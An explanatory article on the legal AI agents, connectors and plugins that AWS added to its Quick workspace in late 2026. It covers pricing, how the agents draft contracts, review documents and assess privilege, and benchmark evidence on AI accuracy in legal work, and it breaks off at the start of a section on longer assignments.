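# Amazon Web Services' AI agents for lawyers

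## What did Amazon Web Services release for lawyers?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, data storage and software over the internet. Haranas (2026) describes it as a $184 billion business in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*. On 30 November 2026, AWS announced artificial intelligence (AI) tools for legal work inside AWS Quick, its AI workspace for businesses. Employees use Quick to ask questions about their company's documents and data, and to delegate tasks such as drafting a report or scheduling a meeting. Li (2026) covered the announcement the same day in *Amazon Web Services rolls out AI agents for lawyers*, an article in the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association. According to the article, AI agents will be able to pull information from systems lawyers already use and prepare drafts and analyses for an attorney to review.

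AWS timed the announcement for the opening of re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. The legal tools are in an "industry catalog", a list from which Quick customers take ready-made tools for their line of business. According to *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026), AWS had posted a notice the day before the announcement describing the catalog as a preview, a trial release of a product not yet ready for general use. Robinson adds that AWS's user guide does not typically recommend preview features for critical or production work. The catalog was still in preview on 4 December, when Millward (2026) wrote about it for the trade magazine CRN in *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools*.

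Lawyers were a small part of the audience. Thakkar (2026), the AWS vice president who announced the changes in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*, led with new programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and introduced the catalog as a set of tools for seven industries. Thakkar names eight companies that already use Quick, including Allianz, BMW Group and New York Life, but none is a law firm. Li notes that Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had launched agent tools for lawyers before AWS did. In October, Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, had counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build a legal offering.

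### Agents, skills, connectors and plugins

The catalog holds four kinds of item, all of which depend on a language model. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. It can answer a question, summarise a contract or draft a letter, but on its own it works only with what it learned in training and what the user gives it.

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other programs. Suppose a lawyer wants to know which of a client's leases end next year. With a language model alone, the lawyer would have to find the leases and paste them in. An agent could search the firm's document store, open each lease, note the end date, put the dates in a table and draft a covering email.

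To do any of that, the agent needs connectors to the document store and the email program. A connector lets an agent read from another program or act in it. AWS gives Outlook, Slack and Salesforce as examples in *Amazon Quick adds new tool settings* (2026), along with programs that a company has written itself and linked through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for joining AI models to other software. Since 2 September 2026 administrators have been able to switch off individual functions within a connector, and a connector's owner can require consent before the agent uses a particular function. A law firm could use such settings to let an agent read from a system but not change anything in it.

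A skill is a reusable set of instructions that tells an agent how to do one kind of task. Robinson reports AWS's example of a skill that drafts a contract from wording a company has already approved and then sends the draft to Docusign, an electronic signature service. The agent reaches Docusign through a connector. A plugin is a package of capabilities for one area of work that a customer can install together.

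Quick already had most of this before November. Teams could publish agents and skills for colleagues to install, and browse a catalog of official skills, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026). The November release added collections for particular industries and ready-built links to the companies that serve those industries.

### What the catalog holds for law

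The seven industries are automotive, financial services, legal, life sciences, oil and gas, power and utilities, and telecommunications. Robinson found one legal plugin, Contract Lifecycle, on AWS's industries page. Attorneys use it to negotiate in Microsoft Word and sign off on every reply to the other side. Robinson doesn't say how many legal agents or skills there are.

The connectors are easier to identify because AWS names the companies behind them. Nine of the companies that Robinson lists from the industries page sell to lawyers or handle contracts. An AWS spokesperson also named six of the nine in a statement emailed to LawSites, a legal technology news site.

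| Company | Main business | In AWS's statement to LawSites |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and publishing | Yes |
| Harvey | AI assistant for law firms and legal departments | Yes |
| Legora | AI assistant for law firms and legal departments | Yes |
| Docusign | Electronic signatures and contract management | Yes |
| Clio | Software for running a law practice, and legal research | Yes |
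| NetDocuments | Document storage for law firms | Yes |
| Epiq | eDiscovery, the handling of electronic records that each side in a lawsuit must hand over | No |
| Luminance | AI for reviewing and negotiating contracts | No |
| Sirion | Contract management | No |

Robinson also reports 32 connector partners, but attributes that number to the industries page as a whole, which covers all seven industries, and gives no separate figure for law. The 32 is therefore probably the total for the catalog, including the legal partners, of which there are at least nine if Docusign, whose customers come from every industry, is counted.

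Three of the nine vendors described their links to Quick on launch day. Epiq said that Quick can use workflows in Epiq AI, Epiq Discover and Epiq Narrate, and can combine material from Epiq's reporting system with public information. Clio said that lawyers working in Quick can ask its Vincent platform a legal question and get back a draft analysis that cites its authorities. Luminance said that it had opened its contract platform to Quick users. ComplexDiscovery, the trade publication that published Robinson's article, discloses that its founder works for a competitor of Epiq.

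In its emailed statement to LawSites, AWS also listed three areas of work for the agents: contracts, investigations and litigation, and tracking new regulation. The litigation work includes privilege assessment, which means deciding which documents a party may withhold because they are confidential communications with its lawyers. This is the most demanding legal task in the offer, but Robinson found no mention of privilege in AWS's public announcement or on the industries page, so the claim rests on the emailed statement. AWS said in the same statement that attorneys keep control of the decision.

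### From Amazon Q to AWS Quick

Quick has changed its name three times in little more than a year, so older articles about it can seem to be about different products. It grew out of Amazon Q Business, an AI assistant for company employees. In October 2025 AWS launched Amazon Quick Suite. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Amazon Quick Suite, an Agentic AI Workspace* (2025) describes it as a workspace where people make requests in ordinary language and the software carries them out across the company's applications. Amazon said at the time that DXC Technology, an IT services company, planned to give it to more than 120,000 users.

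The product was called Amazon Quick by January 2026 and still had that name in September, but AWS had changed it to AWS Quick by late November. *Amazon Quick adds third-party AI agents and expands built-in actions library* (2026) announced in January that users could call on agents from other companies for the first time, starting with Box, Canva and PagerDuty. A user could then query documents stored in Box without leaving Quick. The November legal connectors extend this arrangement to law. Before then, the legal company Epiq had put a compliance tool, Epiq Regulatory Researcher, into market preview on 28 April 2026. Robinson reports that the tool runs on Quick.

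Before Amazon had a catalog for lawyers, it had a section of its website called "Amazon Quick for Legal". *Meet Amazon Quick ‘For Legal’* (2026), published on 15 July 2026 by the news site Artificial Lawyer, described the section, which the site had found by chance. Artificial Lawyer was not impressed. It found a chat window with some suggested prompts for lawyers, such as a request for a non-disclosure agreement. The answers came from a range of language models that Quick reaches through Bedrock, AWS's service for running such models, and Amazon added no legal data of its own. Artificial Lawyer guessed that the product had not attracted more lawyers because it offered little they could not get elsewhere.

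In response, Amazon had changed the title to "How legal teams use Amazon Quick" by 23 July and told Artificial Lawyer that there was no separate legal product. The page was still up on 24 November, under the new product name. AWS uses it to offer help with legal research, contract clauses, first drafts, document review and regulatory change. The entry on reviewing thousands of documents repeats the entry on regulatory change word for word, so it doesn't explain document review. Six days later, AWS told the legal press that document review was one of the tasks Quick supports.

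After the November release, Quick is still structured as a general product. Law is one of seven sections in its catalog, every Quick customer can open that section, and AWS has set no separate price for it. In July, AWS offered lawyers prompts on a web page. Quick now has a plugin for contracts and, more important, a way to reach the research services and document stores that lawyers already use. This partly addresses Artificial Lawyer's complaint about data, though the data belong to Thomson Reuters, Clio and the other partners, not to Amazon.

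Rahul Pathak, the vice president who leads AWS's sales and marketing of data and AI services, told Millward that Quick for industries is "a starting point" with much still to be added, and he expects partners to add a good deal of it. Morris Singer, who leads AWS's work on business applications and industries, described it as a chance for attorneys and law firms to build on the many tools they have bought over the past few years and add their own know-how. Going by these descriptions, a firm gets some ready-made parts, and how well the product works for a given practice will depend on what the firm and its vendors add.

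### Who can use it, and at what price

Customers on any Quick plan can use the industry features, Robinson reports, citing AWS's industries page. A law firm therefore pays the price of its Quick plan. On 23 November, a week before the launch, AWS listed six plans on its pricing page. Free, Plus and Max are for individuals and small teams, who can sign up with an email address. Essentials, Professional and Enterprise are for organisations with an AWS account. AWS had added the Free and Plus plans in April, according to its *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026).

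| Plan | Price per user per month | Fixed fee per account per month | Agent hours per user per month | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (one user) | $0 | None | – | 1 GB |
| Plus (up to 300 users) | $20 on annual billing, $25 on monthly | None | – | 10 GB |
| Max (up to 300 users) | $100 on annual billing, $125 on monthly | None | – | 50 GB |
| Essentials | $3 | $250 | 1 (3 until 31 January 2027) | 1 GB |
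| Professional | $20 | $250 | 8 | 25 GB |
| Enterprise | $40 | $250 | 18 | 50 GB |

The fixed fee makes Professional more expensive per lawyer for small firms. A firm with five lawyers would pay $350 a month, or $70 each, while one with 200 would pay $4,250, or about $21 each. The smaller firm could choose Plus for $100 to $125 in total, but it would go without the controls that start with Essentials, such as role-based permissions and a choice of where data is stored. Firms that handle client secrets may consider those controls necessary.

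For heavy users, agent hours matter more than the subscription. Agent hours measure the time Quick spends working on a user's requests. AWS counts this time by the second and excludes the time the user spends reading the results. A task that runs several steps in parallel can use more than 15 minutes of the allowance in 15 minutes, and the mode with the most reasoning uses the allowance fastest. Time Quick spends waiting for an outside program to respond generally counts too. The legal agents rely on outside programs such as Clio's and Epiq's, so waiting could make up a noticeable part of a law firm's use.

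Each extra agent hour costs $3. On Professional, an administrator must first set a limit that permits extra hours, while Enterprise users can go over unless an administrator stops them. A lawyer who needs 20 agent hours a month would cost $56 on Professional ($20 plus 12 extra hours) and $46 on Enterprise ($40 plus two), before the fixed fee. The two plans cost the same at about 14 hours and 40 minutes a month. AWS's pricing page has no example from legal work, so a firm cannot tell from it how many agent hours a contract negotiation or a large document review would take. The firm would have to measure that itself, which it can do cheaply because AWS waives both the subscription and the fixed fee for 30 days for up to 25 users on the Enterprise plan.

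The terms for individuals are less clear. AWS lists the desktop program as part of the Free plan on its pricing page, but its FAQ omits Free from the plans that include the program. Either way, new users get 30 days of Plus and can invite up to ten colleagues.

Using the legal tools probably costs more than the price of Quick. Connectors link Quick to services such as Harvey and NetDocuments, and Singer's remark about tools that firms have already bought suggests that each firm brings its own subscriptions. If so, a firm that already pays for several of the nine services would add Quick for tens of dollars per lawyer, while one that pays for none would get the contract plugin and the general assistant but have little use for most of the legal connectors.

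## How do the agents carry out a piece of legal work?

AWS's user guide describes how Quick works for any customer. The legal tools consist of the same agents, skills, connectors and plugins, so they presumably work the same way, though AWS has said little about how they apply to law. A lawyer starts a job by making a request. Quick picks a skill, collects material through connectors and gives both to a language model, which writes a draft. The lawyer reviews the draft and decides what to do with it. Quick can then carry out the decision in another program, for example by sending a contract out for signature.

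### From the request to the draft

The lawyer types the request in ordinary language. According to AWS's *Use a chat agent*, the agent bases its answer on the latest approved data that colleagues have shared with that lawyer. Two lawyers in the same firm can therefore get different answers to the same question.

Quick then needs a skill that fits the request. According to AWS's *Skills and agents*, which covers the desktop program, the user can start a skill by naming it, pressing a Run button, or letting Quick load one automatically when it seems relevant. Every skill has a name, a description and step-by-step instructions, which can include checks on the result and guidance for when a step fails. A skill can also include reference files, such as templates, and tools, which are functions the model can call. Quick loads all this into the conversation without changing the model itself, so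 the model works from the skill's instructions as well as the lawyer's request.

Some of the built-in skills are for long jobs. One keeps a plan up to date as the work progresses, and another splits a task into parts that run at the same time. Both would suit a job like reading 300 leases, but AWS doesn't say whether the legal agents use them.

Quick also draws on a knowledge graph of background information about the user, which records people, projects, organisations and events and how they relate to each other. It builds a separate graph for each user from the files and data sources that user has connected, according to AWS's *Your knowledge graph and My context*. When someone asks about a project, Quick uses the graph to find the people involved, recent meetings and related documents. A lawyer could ask for "the latest draft of the Henderson lease" without explaining who Henderson is or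 where the lease is stored. But if the graph confused two clients with similar names, Quick might open the wrong file.

The agents get documents through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). AWS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) integration* explains that the outside company runs a server that offers a set of tools, and Quick registers each tool as an action its assistant can use. A document store might offer separate tools for searching, opening a file and saving a new version. To find a document, the model produces a request for the search tool with search terms. Quick passes the request to the store's server and returns the results to the model, which may then request another search or open one of the files. A single question from a lawyer can lead to many such exchanges.

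Because MCP is an open standard, a legal software company can build one server and use it with many AI assistants. It is unclear which of the legal connectors work this way. AWS and its partners had not yet published details of the connectors when Robinson wrote on 2 December.

AWS's *Amazon Quick adds new tool settings and Model Context Protocol (MCP) sync* (2026) announced that Quick automatically picks up new tools as vendors add them. The MCP guide, which predates that change, gives a 60-second limit for each operation, after which it fails. If the limit still applies, a partner's system could not review thousands of documents in a single operation. It would have to start the review and let Quick collect the results later.

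Some older programs have no connector. For those, AWS says that the desktop version of Quick can work through the user's web browser.

Once Quick has the material, one of the language models it accesses through Bedrock writes the draft. According to the desktop guide, users can choose Fast, Balanced or Smart for scheduled tasks. The guide does not list the models behind these labels, so a firm cannot tell from the label which company's model drafted its contract.

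### Where Quick stops for the lawyer

By default, Quick lets an agent read from other programs without asking, but it requires the user's consent each time before the agent changes anything in them. An agent could search a document store 20 times without interrupting the lawyer, then stop to ask before saving a new file there. Users can change both defaults for themselves, as AWS's *Connectors* explains. The person in charge of a connector can overrule users' choices by making a tool always ask or by turning the tool off.

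Quick treats an MCP tool as one that makes changes unless the vendor has marked it as read-only. If a research company forgot to mark its search tool, lawyers would have to approve every search until someone changed the setting. New tools added by an automatic update stay off until the connector's owner turns them on.

These pauses control what an agent does in other programs, but they don't check the quality of its legal work. A lawyer who lets Quick send a contract still has to read it to know whether its terms are acceptable. Li reports that attorneys must sign off on certain decisions, including whether to accept proposed terms and whether a document is privileged. AWS has given more detail about how this sign-off works for contracts than for privilege.

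### The three workflows

AWS described three workflows in a statement emailed to LawSites. The table combines that statement with AWS's other descriptions of legal work in Quick and marks what is inferred.

| Workflow | What goes in | What comes out | What the lawyer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract drafting and negotiation | Approved wording, templates, the other side's changes | A draft contract; proposed replies (inferred) | Which terms to accept; whether to send each reply |
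| Investigations and litigation | Matter files, evidence, legal research | Timelines linked to sources, document review, privilege assessment, case assessment, due diligence | Whether a document is privileged; how to run the case (inferred) |
| Tracking new regulation | New and proposed rules (inferred) | A digest | Whether a rule affects the client and what to do about it (inferred) |

### One contract, from request to signature

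Suppose a hotel group's in-house lawyer asks Quick to draft a two-year contract with a laundry company. AWS's example skill would draft the contract from approved wording, the Contract Lifecycle plugin would handle the negotiation, and the skill would then send the result to Docusign. AWS has not described the two working together, so combining them here is an inference.

Quick first needs the approved wording. AWS tells legal teams that Quick can write drafts from their own templates and clause libraries. The skill could include these as reference files, or Quick could fetch them from a document store such as NetDocuments. Quick also needs facts that aren't in the templates, such as the price and the number of hotels. If the purchasing manager agreed the price by email, Quick could find the message through its Outlook connector, using the knowledge graph to identify who was involved. AWS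 describes these abilities in general but doesn't describe using them in this way.

The model then puts the draft together. Approved wording leaves less for it to make up, but it still has to choose the right clauses and fill in the blanks, and the lawyer needs to check both. The lawyer could do this in Quick Docs, the word processor that AWS began to release in November. Agents can make tracked edits there and reply to comments, according to Thakkar. Quick can also detect new information that affects a draft and propose an edit. For example, if the purchasing manager emailed that the price had gone up, Quick might suggest a change to the payment clause.

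The laundry company's lawyer sends the draft back with changes, including a cap on the laundry's liability at three months' fees. The hotel group's lawyer now uses the plugin in Microsoft Word. AWS has not explained how the plugin analyses the changes. Presumably an agent compares each one with the approved wording and suggests whether to accept it, reject it or offer a compromise.

An older AWS tutorial, *Build an intelligent contract management solution with Amazon Quick Suite*, describes in more detail how agents can divide up a contract review. HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing education school, reposted it. Customers who follow the tutorial build their own system, which people use through Quick while several agents run on Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. In the example, a coordinating agent receives a service agreement and decides which kinds of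 analysis the agreement needs. A legal agent extracts the parties, payment terms and obligations. A risk agent looks for financial exposure and possible negotiating leverage for the customer, and a compliance agent checks the agreement against regulations. The coordinating agent then combines their findings into one report. The November plugin may work differently, but the tutorial shows what a lawyer could expect to receive, which is a report on the contract that leaves the lawyer to decide what to concede.

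The hotel group's lawyer has to make that choice about the liability cap. An agent with access to the group's earlier contracts could report that the group has never accepted less than 12 months' fees. Whether to give way this time depends on how much the hotels would lose if clean sheets stopped arriving, and on how easily they could find another laundry. The lawyer may need to ask the people who run the hotels. The plugin then requires sign-off before the reply goes to the other side.

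When both sides agree, Quick sends the contract to Docusign. This changes something in another program, so Quick should pause for consent under the default settings. The pause matters because AWS's example of the skill, as Robinson reports it, goes from drafting to Docusign with no mention of a review. A lawyer who sends out dozens of identical non-disclosure agreements might be tempted to let the Docusign tool run without asking. The company can prevent that by setting the tool to ask every user every time.

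The work continues after a contract is signed. AWS says Quick can extract important clauses and track obligations across all of a legal team's contracts. The hotel group could use this to find contracts that renew automatically next spring and cancel those it no longer wants.

### Investigations and litigation

If the laundry company misses its deliveries and the hotel group sues, the lawyers move to the litigation workflow. They start with matter files, evidence and legal research. Quick helps them use these to assemble timelines, review documents, assess privilege and the case, and carry out due diligence.

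A timeline is the easiest of these to check. An agent could go through the emails, delivery notes and invoices, pick out the dated events and put them in order. Because each entry links to its source, a lawyer can open the delivery note and confirm that the sheets arrived on 4 March. But an email that the agent never found leaves no entry to check, so the lawyer would have to search for missing events separately.

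AWS has not said which part of Quick builds the timelines. It may be Quick Research, an agent that draws up a research plan, gathers evidence from company data and the internet, and writes a report with citations.

Document review means sorting documents, usually by whether they are relevant to the dispute or to what the other side has asked for. In a lawsuit over a laundry contract, there might be several thousand emails to sort. An agent would read each one, compare it with the lawyers' instructions and suggest a label. AWS names the task but doesn't describe the steps, so this description is inferred from how such reviews normally work.

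Privilege assessment is harder because the same words can be privileged in one email and not in another. If a hotel manager emails the in-house lawyer to ask whether the group can end the contract early, the email is probably privileged because the manager is asking for legal advice in confidence. A message to colleagues about delivery times probably isn't privileged, even if the manager copies in the lawyer. An agent needs to know who the lawyers are, who else received the message and why the sender wrote it. The knowledge graph might help identify the people, but the agent has to infer the purpose from the text and its context. AWS says that attorneys decide, but it has not said whether they see every document or only those the agent flags. It also has not published accuracy figures for this work.

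In case assessment, a lawyer estimates how strong a client's position is and what the dispute might cost. The hotel group's lawyer could ask an agent for the main arguments on each side, with the evidence for them, and use the answer to advise on whether to settle. In due diligence, lawyers examine a company's contracts, debts and disputes before a client buys it or lends it money. If the hotel group wanted to buy the laundry instead of suing it, an agent could search the laundry's contracts for clauses that let its customers leave when the owner changes. The lawyer would then decide which of those clauses put the purchase at risk. AWS has not described either task in this much detail, so both examples are inferred from the general workflow.

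### A digest of coming regulation

AWS's third workflow produces a digest of coming regulation, a task often called horizon scanning. AWS says on its page for legal teams that Quick can watch for new regulations and flag relevant changes early. The hotel group might want to know about changes to employment law, or about new limits on chemicals in wastewater, which would affect its laundry supplier.

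Quick probably does this with a scheduled agent, which repeats a task at set times. The user writes the instructions, sets the times, chooses a model and connects any outside sources the agent needs. One example in the desktop guide is an agent that searches the web every week for news about particular companies and writes a summary. A lawyer could have it search for news about regulators instead. As of June, scheduled agents in the desktop program ran only while the user's computer was on and the program was open. If the laptop was closed at the set time, the agent did not run until its next scheduled time.

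When the digest arrives, the lawyer has to decide whether each change matters, since a proposed rule may never become law or may exempt companies below a certain size. AWS has not described how its agents judge which changes are relevant, so a lawyer who relies on the digest would need to check occasionally that it isn't leaving out important ones.

### What Quick does and what its partners do

The lawyer makes the request and receives the result in Quick, which can pass part of the job to a partner's system. AWS says Quick can combine data from several connected services in one conversation, so a lawyer could use a firm's documents and a partner's legal research in the same piece of work.

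When a lawyer uses Quick with Clio's Vincent, Vincent does the legal research. Quick sends Vincent a question, such as whether a hotel can end a supply contract after three missed deliveries, and could then work Vincent's analysis into a memo for the client. Because Quick's own model would be rewriting Vincent's text, the lawyer should check the citations in the finished memo as well as in Vincent's analysis.

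Luminance's chief executive, Eleanor Lightbody, said that the link to its contract platform "helps more people understand those commitments and act on them." She seems to mean people outside the legal department, such as a hotel manager who wants to know how much notice the laundry contract requires. Luminance's system would presumably find and interpret the clause, and Quick would give the manager the answer.

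Epiq's connection to Quick is for lawsuits and investigations. Epiq says clients can use it, for example, to respond to subpoenas and regulators' requests, prepare for depositions, run internal investigations, and handle matters in several languages. To prepare for a deposition, which is an interview under oath before trial, a lawyer might ask Quick to gather what a witness wrote about a particular event. The lawyer asks the questions in Quick, but the documents and search tools are on Epiq's platform.

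Epiq's examples do not include privilege review, though Epiq said the list was incomplete. It is therefore unclear whether Quick's own model does the privilege assessment that AWS describes or a partner's review system does it and returns the results. A firm would want to know which, because the two could perform very differently on the same documents.

In AWS's example, Docusign only collects the signatures. Much less is known about what the connections to Thomson Reuters, Harvey, Legora, NetDocuments and Sirion do. Harvey and Legora are themselves AI assistants, so Quick might hand them whole tasks, as it has been able to do with some other companies' agents since January. NetDocuments stores documents, so it more likely supplies files for Quick to read.

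### Skills that lawyers build themselves

Lawyers can create their own skills without programming. In the desktop program, they choose "Create with AI" and describe the skill in ordinary language. Quick writes the instructions, selects the tools and saves them in a text file, which the lawyer can read and change before using the skill.

The hotel group's lawyer might ask for a skill that checks every supplier's contract against five points, including the notice period and the cap on liability. For each point, the skill could list the preferred wording, an acceptable alternative and the cases that need a senior lawyer. It could also require the agent to report a missing clause instead of guessing what the parties meant. Many legal departments already keep such guidance in a document called a playbook, which the lawyer could attach as a reference file.

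A user can also make a skill by uploading a file of instructions that someone else has written. After Quick completes a task with several steps, it may offer to save the method as a skill, which can spare a lawyer from having to correct the agent's approach again. The saved instructions are still worth reading, since they could include a choice that was right only for that contract.

Besides skills, a lawyer can build a "flow" in Quick this way by describing a repeatable process, such as sending contracts to the right person for approval. With an administrator's permission, users can also create custom chat agents and link them to particular sources and actions. A firm could set one up to answer questions using its own employment law guidance.

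AWS expects lawyers to do much of this work. Morris Singer of AWS told Millward that some attorneys were already becoming "citizen developers", people who build software tools without being professional programmers. He also said that organisations were making connectors, skills and practice standards available to large numbers of staff. Sharing these could save time when the instructions are good, but it would also spread any mistake in the instructions to everyone who uses the skill. A firm would do well to have a second lawyer test each skill on old contracts before sharing it.

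## How accurate are AI tools at this kind of work?

AWS has published no accuracy figures for legal work in Quick. Robinson looked at the announcements AWS and Epiq issued on 30 November and found no accuracy rate, error rate or estimate of time saved for reviewing documents through Quick. ComplexDiscovery has a tie to a competitor of Epiq, but anyone can check this finding against the two announcements.

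Epiq also sells a tool specifically for privilege review. On its product page, Epiq promises users metrics, reasoning and citations for the tool's decisions, and in a brochure it says they can check the tool's precision and recall. Epiq gives no results in either place, so a firm would have to try the tool on its own documents to learn how accurate it is.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of other tools and a trial of Clio's Vincent. In most of these tests, AI found most of the documents lawyers were looking for, or got most parts of an assignment right. It got a whole assignment right much less often.

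### Recall and precision

Researchers usually judge document review by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the documents lawyers are looking for that a tool finds. Precision is the share of the documents it flags that are what the lawyers wanted. A tool could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, but its precision would be very low and the lawyers would still have to read the whole collection.

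Take an invented example. A company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are privileged, and uses a tool with 95% recall and 76% precision.

| | Privileged | Not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 1,500 | 6,250 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 93,500 | 93,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

A lawyer who checks all the flagged documents and no others reads about 6% of the collection and can correct all 1,500 false alarms. But the lawyer won't see the 250 privileged documents the tool missed, which are among the 93,750 it didn't flag, and the company may hand them to the other side.

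This problem would not be visible from a single accuracy figure. The tool in the example labels 98,250 of the 100,000 documents correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but a tool that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. For privilege, a buyer should therefore ask for recall first and then for precision, which determines how much reading is left.

### Sorting documents for a lawsuit

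The law firm Redgrave ran one of the most detailed recent tests of AI document review and published it in June 2026. Redgrave tested a tool made by Relativity. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, describes it in *Results Are In* on Relativity's website.

Redgrave twice reviewed about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry to find the "responsive" ones, meaning those a party would have to hand over. A document counted only if it contained evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In one review, a language model labelled the documents according to a lawyer's instructions. In the other, 24 people read documents in an order set by older machine-learning software, which learns from reviewers' decisions as they go.

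An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and found 73 responsive ones. The table gives the results measured against the expert's labels, with a plausible range for each true figure.

| | Language model | Review team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
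| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

On these figures, the AI missed far fewer documents, but more than two in three of its flags were wrong. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argue that the two recall figures measure different jobs. In the team's review, a document counted as found only if the software picked it and a human reviewer agreed, whereas the AI's picks counted without a human check.

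When Cormack and Grossman applied the human check to both, recall was 59.5% for the AI and 64% for the older software. Without the check, it was 88% for the AI and 97% for the older software, although reaching 97% would probably take too much human reading to be worthwhile. They conclude that the two approaches are about equally effective. They also found that a method from their earlier research matched the AI after being trained on human decisions about only 2,000 documents.

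The evidence for the saving in time is stronger than the evidence for the advantage in recall. Redgrave's team reviewed roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, so labelling 2,000 documents for Cormack and Grossman's method would take about 50 to 65 hours. That is more than 18 hours, but still a small fraction of 1,123 hours.

Even the expert's labels were uncertain. Human reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* points to another weakness. The expert looked again at 151 documents that only the AI had called responsive, this time seeing the AI's reasons, and changed ten of them to responsive. Nobody checked whether those changes corrected the expert's mistakes or whether the AI's reasons were merely persuasive. Lawyers who read an agent's reasons before forming their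 own view could have the same problem.

These results are only a rough guide to Quick's accuracy. Redgrave tested a specialised review product with instructions that one lawyer had prepared for one case, and neither the product nor the instructions are part of Quick. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid lawsuits received heavy press coverage, so the results may not apply to less publicised cases. A language model's training data could have included a good deal about opioid marketing, but it would include nothing about a hotel group's dispute with its laundry service.

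A much smaller test had a similar result. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes research by Decover, which sells a document review system. The model with the highest recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 26 of the 27 responsive documents but flagged 58 documents in all. With so few responsive documents, one more miss would have lowered its recall by almost four percentage points.

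### Privilege review

Redgrave tested responsiveness. Privilege is probably harder to judge, because it depends on the people and their purpose as well as on the subject.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes the law firm's use of Relativity's privilege tool in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. Before the tool could start, one of the firm's attorneys spent nearly two weeks working out which side each law firm, lawyer and outside party was on. The sides matter because an email to the client's own lawyer may be privileged, but sharing it with the other side's lawyer can destroy the protection.

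The tool then gave each document a prediction, a category and reasons. Some categories were for borderline documents, such as emails to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice. The firm found the categories very useful for deciding what people should check next but made little use of the reasons. The work still needed a lot of human review, partly because Relativity designed the tool to favour recall over precision.

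Arnold & Porter says the process saved about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract attorneys read every document. The firm doesn't report recall or precision, so it's unclear how many privileged documents the process missed. It also warns that the saving could disappear in very large cases, because Relativity charges for each document, or in very small ones, where the preparation would cost too much.

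A firm using Quick would probably need to do similar preparation. Quick's knowledge graph may include the firm's staff and clients, but somebody would still have to specify which outside lawyers were on the client's side in a particular dispute. The cost would be calculated differently because Quick charges for agent time rather than per document.

### Legal research

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published its first comparison of legal AI tools in February 2025. The comparison covered Vincent, Harvey and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, whose makers now have connectors in Quick. The seven tasks included marking up contracts and building chronologies, which AWS also offers. But the tools have had almost two years of updates, so their scores are a poor guide to the current versions.

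In October 2025, Vals AI tested AI products on 200 legal research questions about US law. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products matched or exceeded the accuracy of human lawyers. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the test did not include the market leaders. It covered ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, none of which is among the nine Quick partners.

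Researchers at Vals AI have since set a harder test. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 413 questions about US law that practising attorneys wrote and reviewed. Each question came with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered the questions as agents, with tools for searching the web, finding court opinions and reading documents. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and its citations were valid.

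The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest to 12.6%. With partial credit, scores ranged from 68% to 86%. In 29.5% of cases, the answer lacked at least one of the points the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the main legal conclusion. In another 4.3%, the answer contained every point but failed because of a bad citation.

A language model graded the answers. In a trial on 341 individual points, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed among themselves. The published results compare models with each other, so a 42.9% pass rate doesn't mean a lawyer would do better.

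Quick isn't one of the 13 systems, but three of the findings are relevant to anyone using an agent for research. First, access to sources made a large difference. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the tools and allowed only one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. This suggests that a lawyer should use Quick for research only when it has a good legal source to search, such as Clio's or Thomson Reuters's.

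Models that worked longer weren't more reliable. Kimi K2.6 used its tools an average of 112 times per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 used its tools 29 times. Firms that pay for extra agent hours may therefore not get better results.

Third, the models struggled to reconcile conflicting authorities. They passed 20.4% of the questions that required this, compared with 29.9% of the others. Pass rates also varied by area of law, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. A firm that tried Quick on a few health law questions could easily overestimate how well it would handle family law.

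### Longer assignments

AWS sells Quick mainly as a way to delegate whole pieces of work. The closest test of this is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, another AWS partner. In each task, an agent receives an instruction and a client's file and must produce a finished piece of work, according to *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). In one public example, the agent must report which of a company's contracts restrict a change of owner. The hotel group would need the same kind of report if it wanted to buy its laundry supplier.

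Two organisations have recently run 44 or so current models and settings through Harvey's private tasks, 120 in each case.

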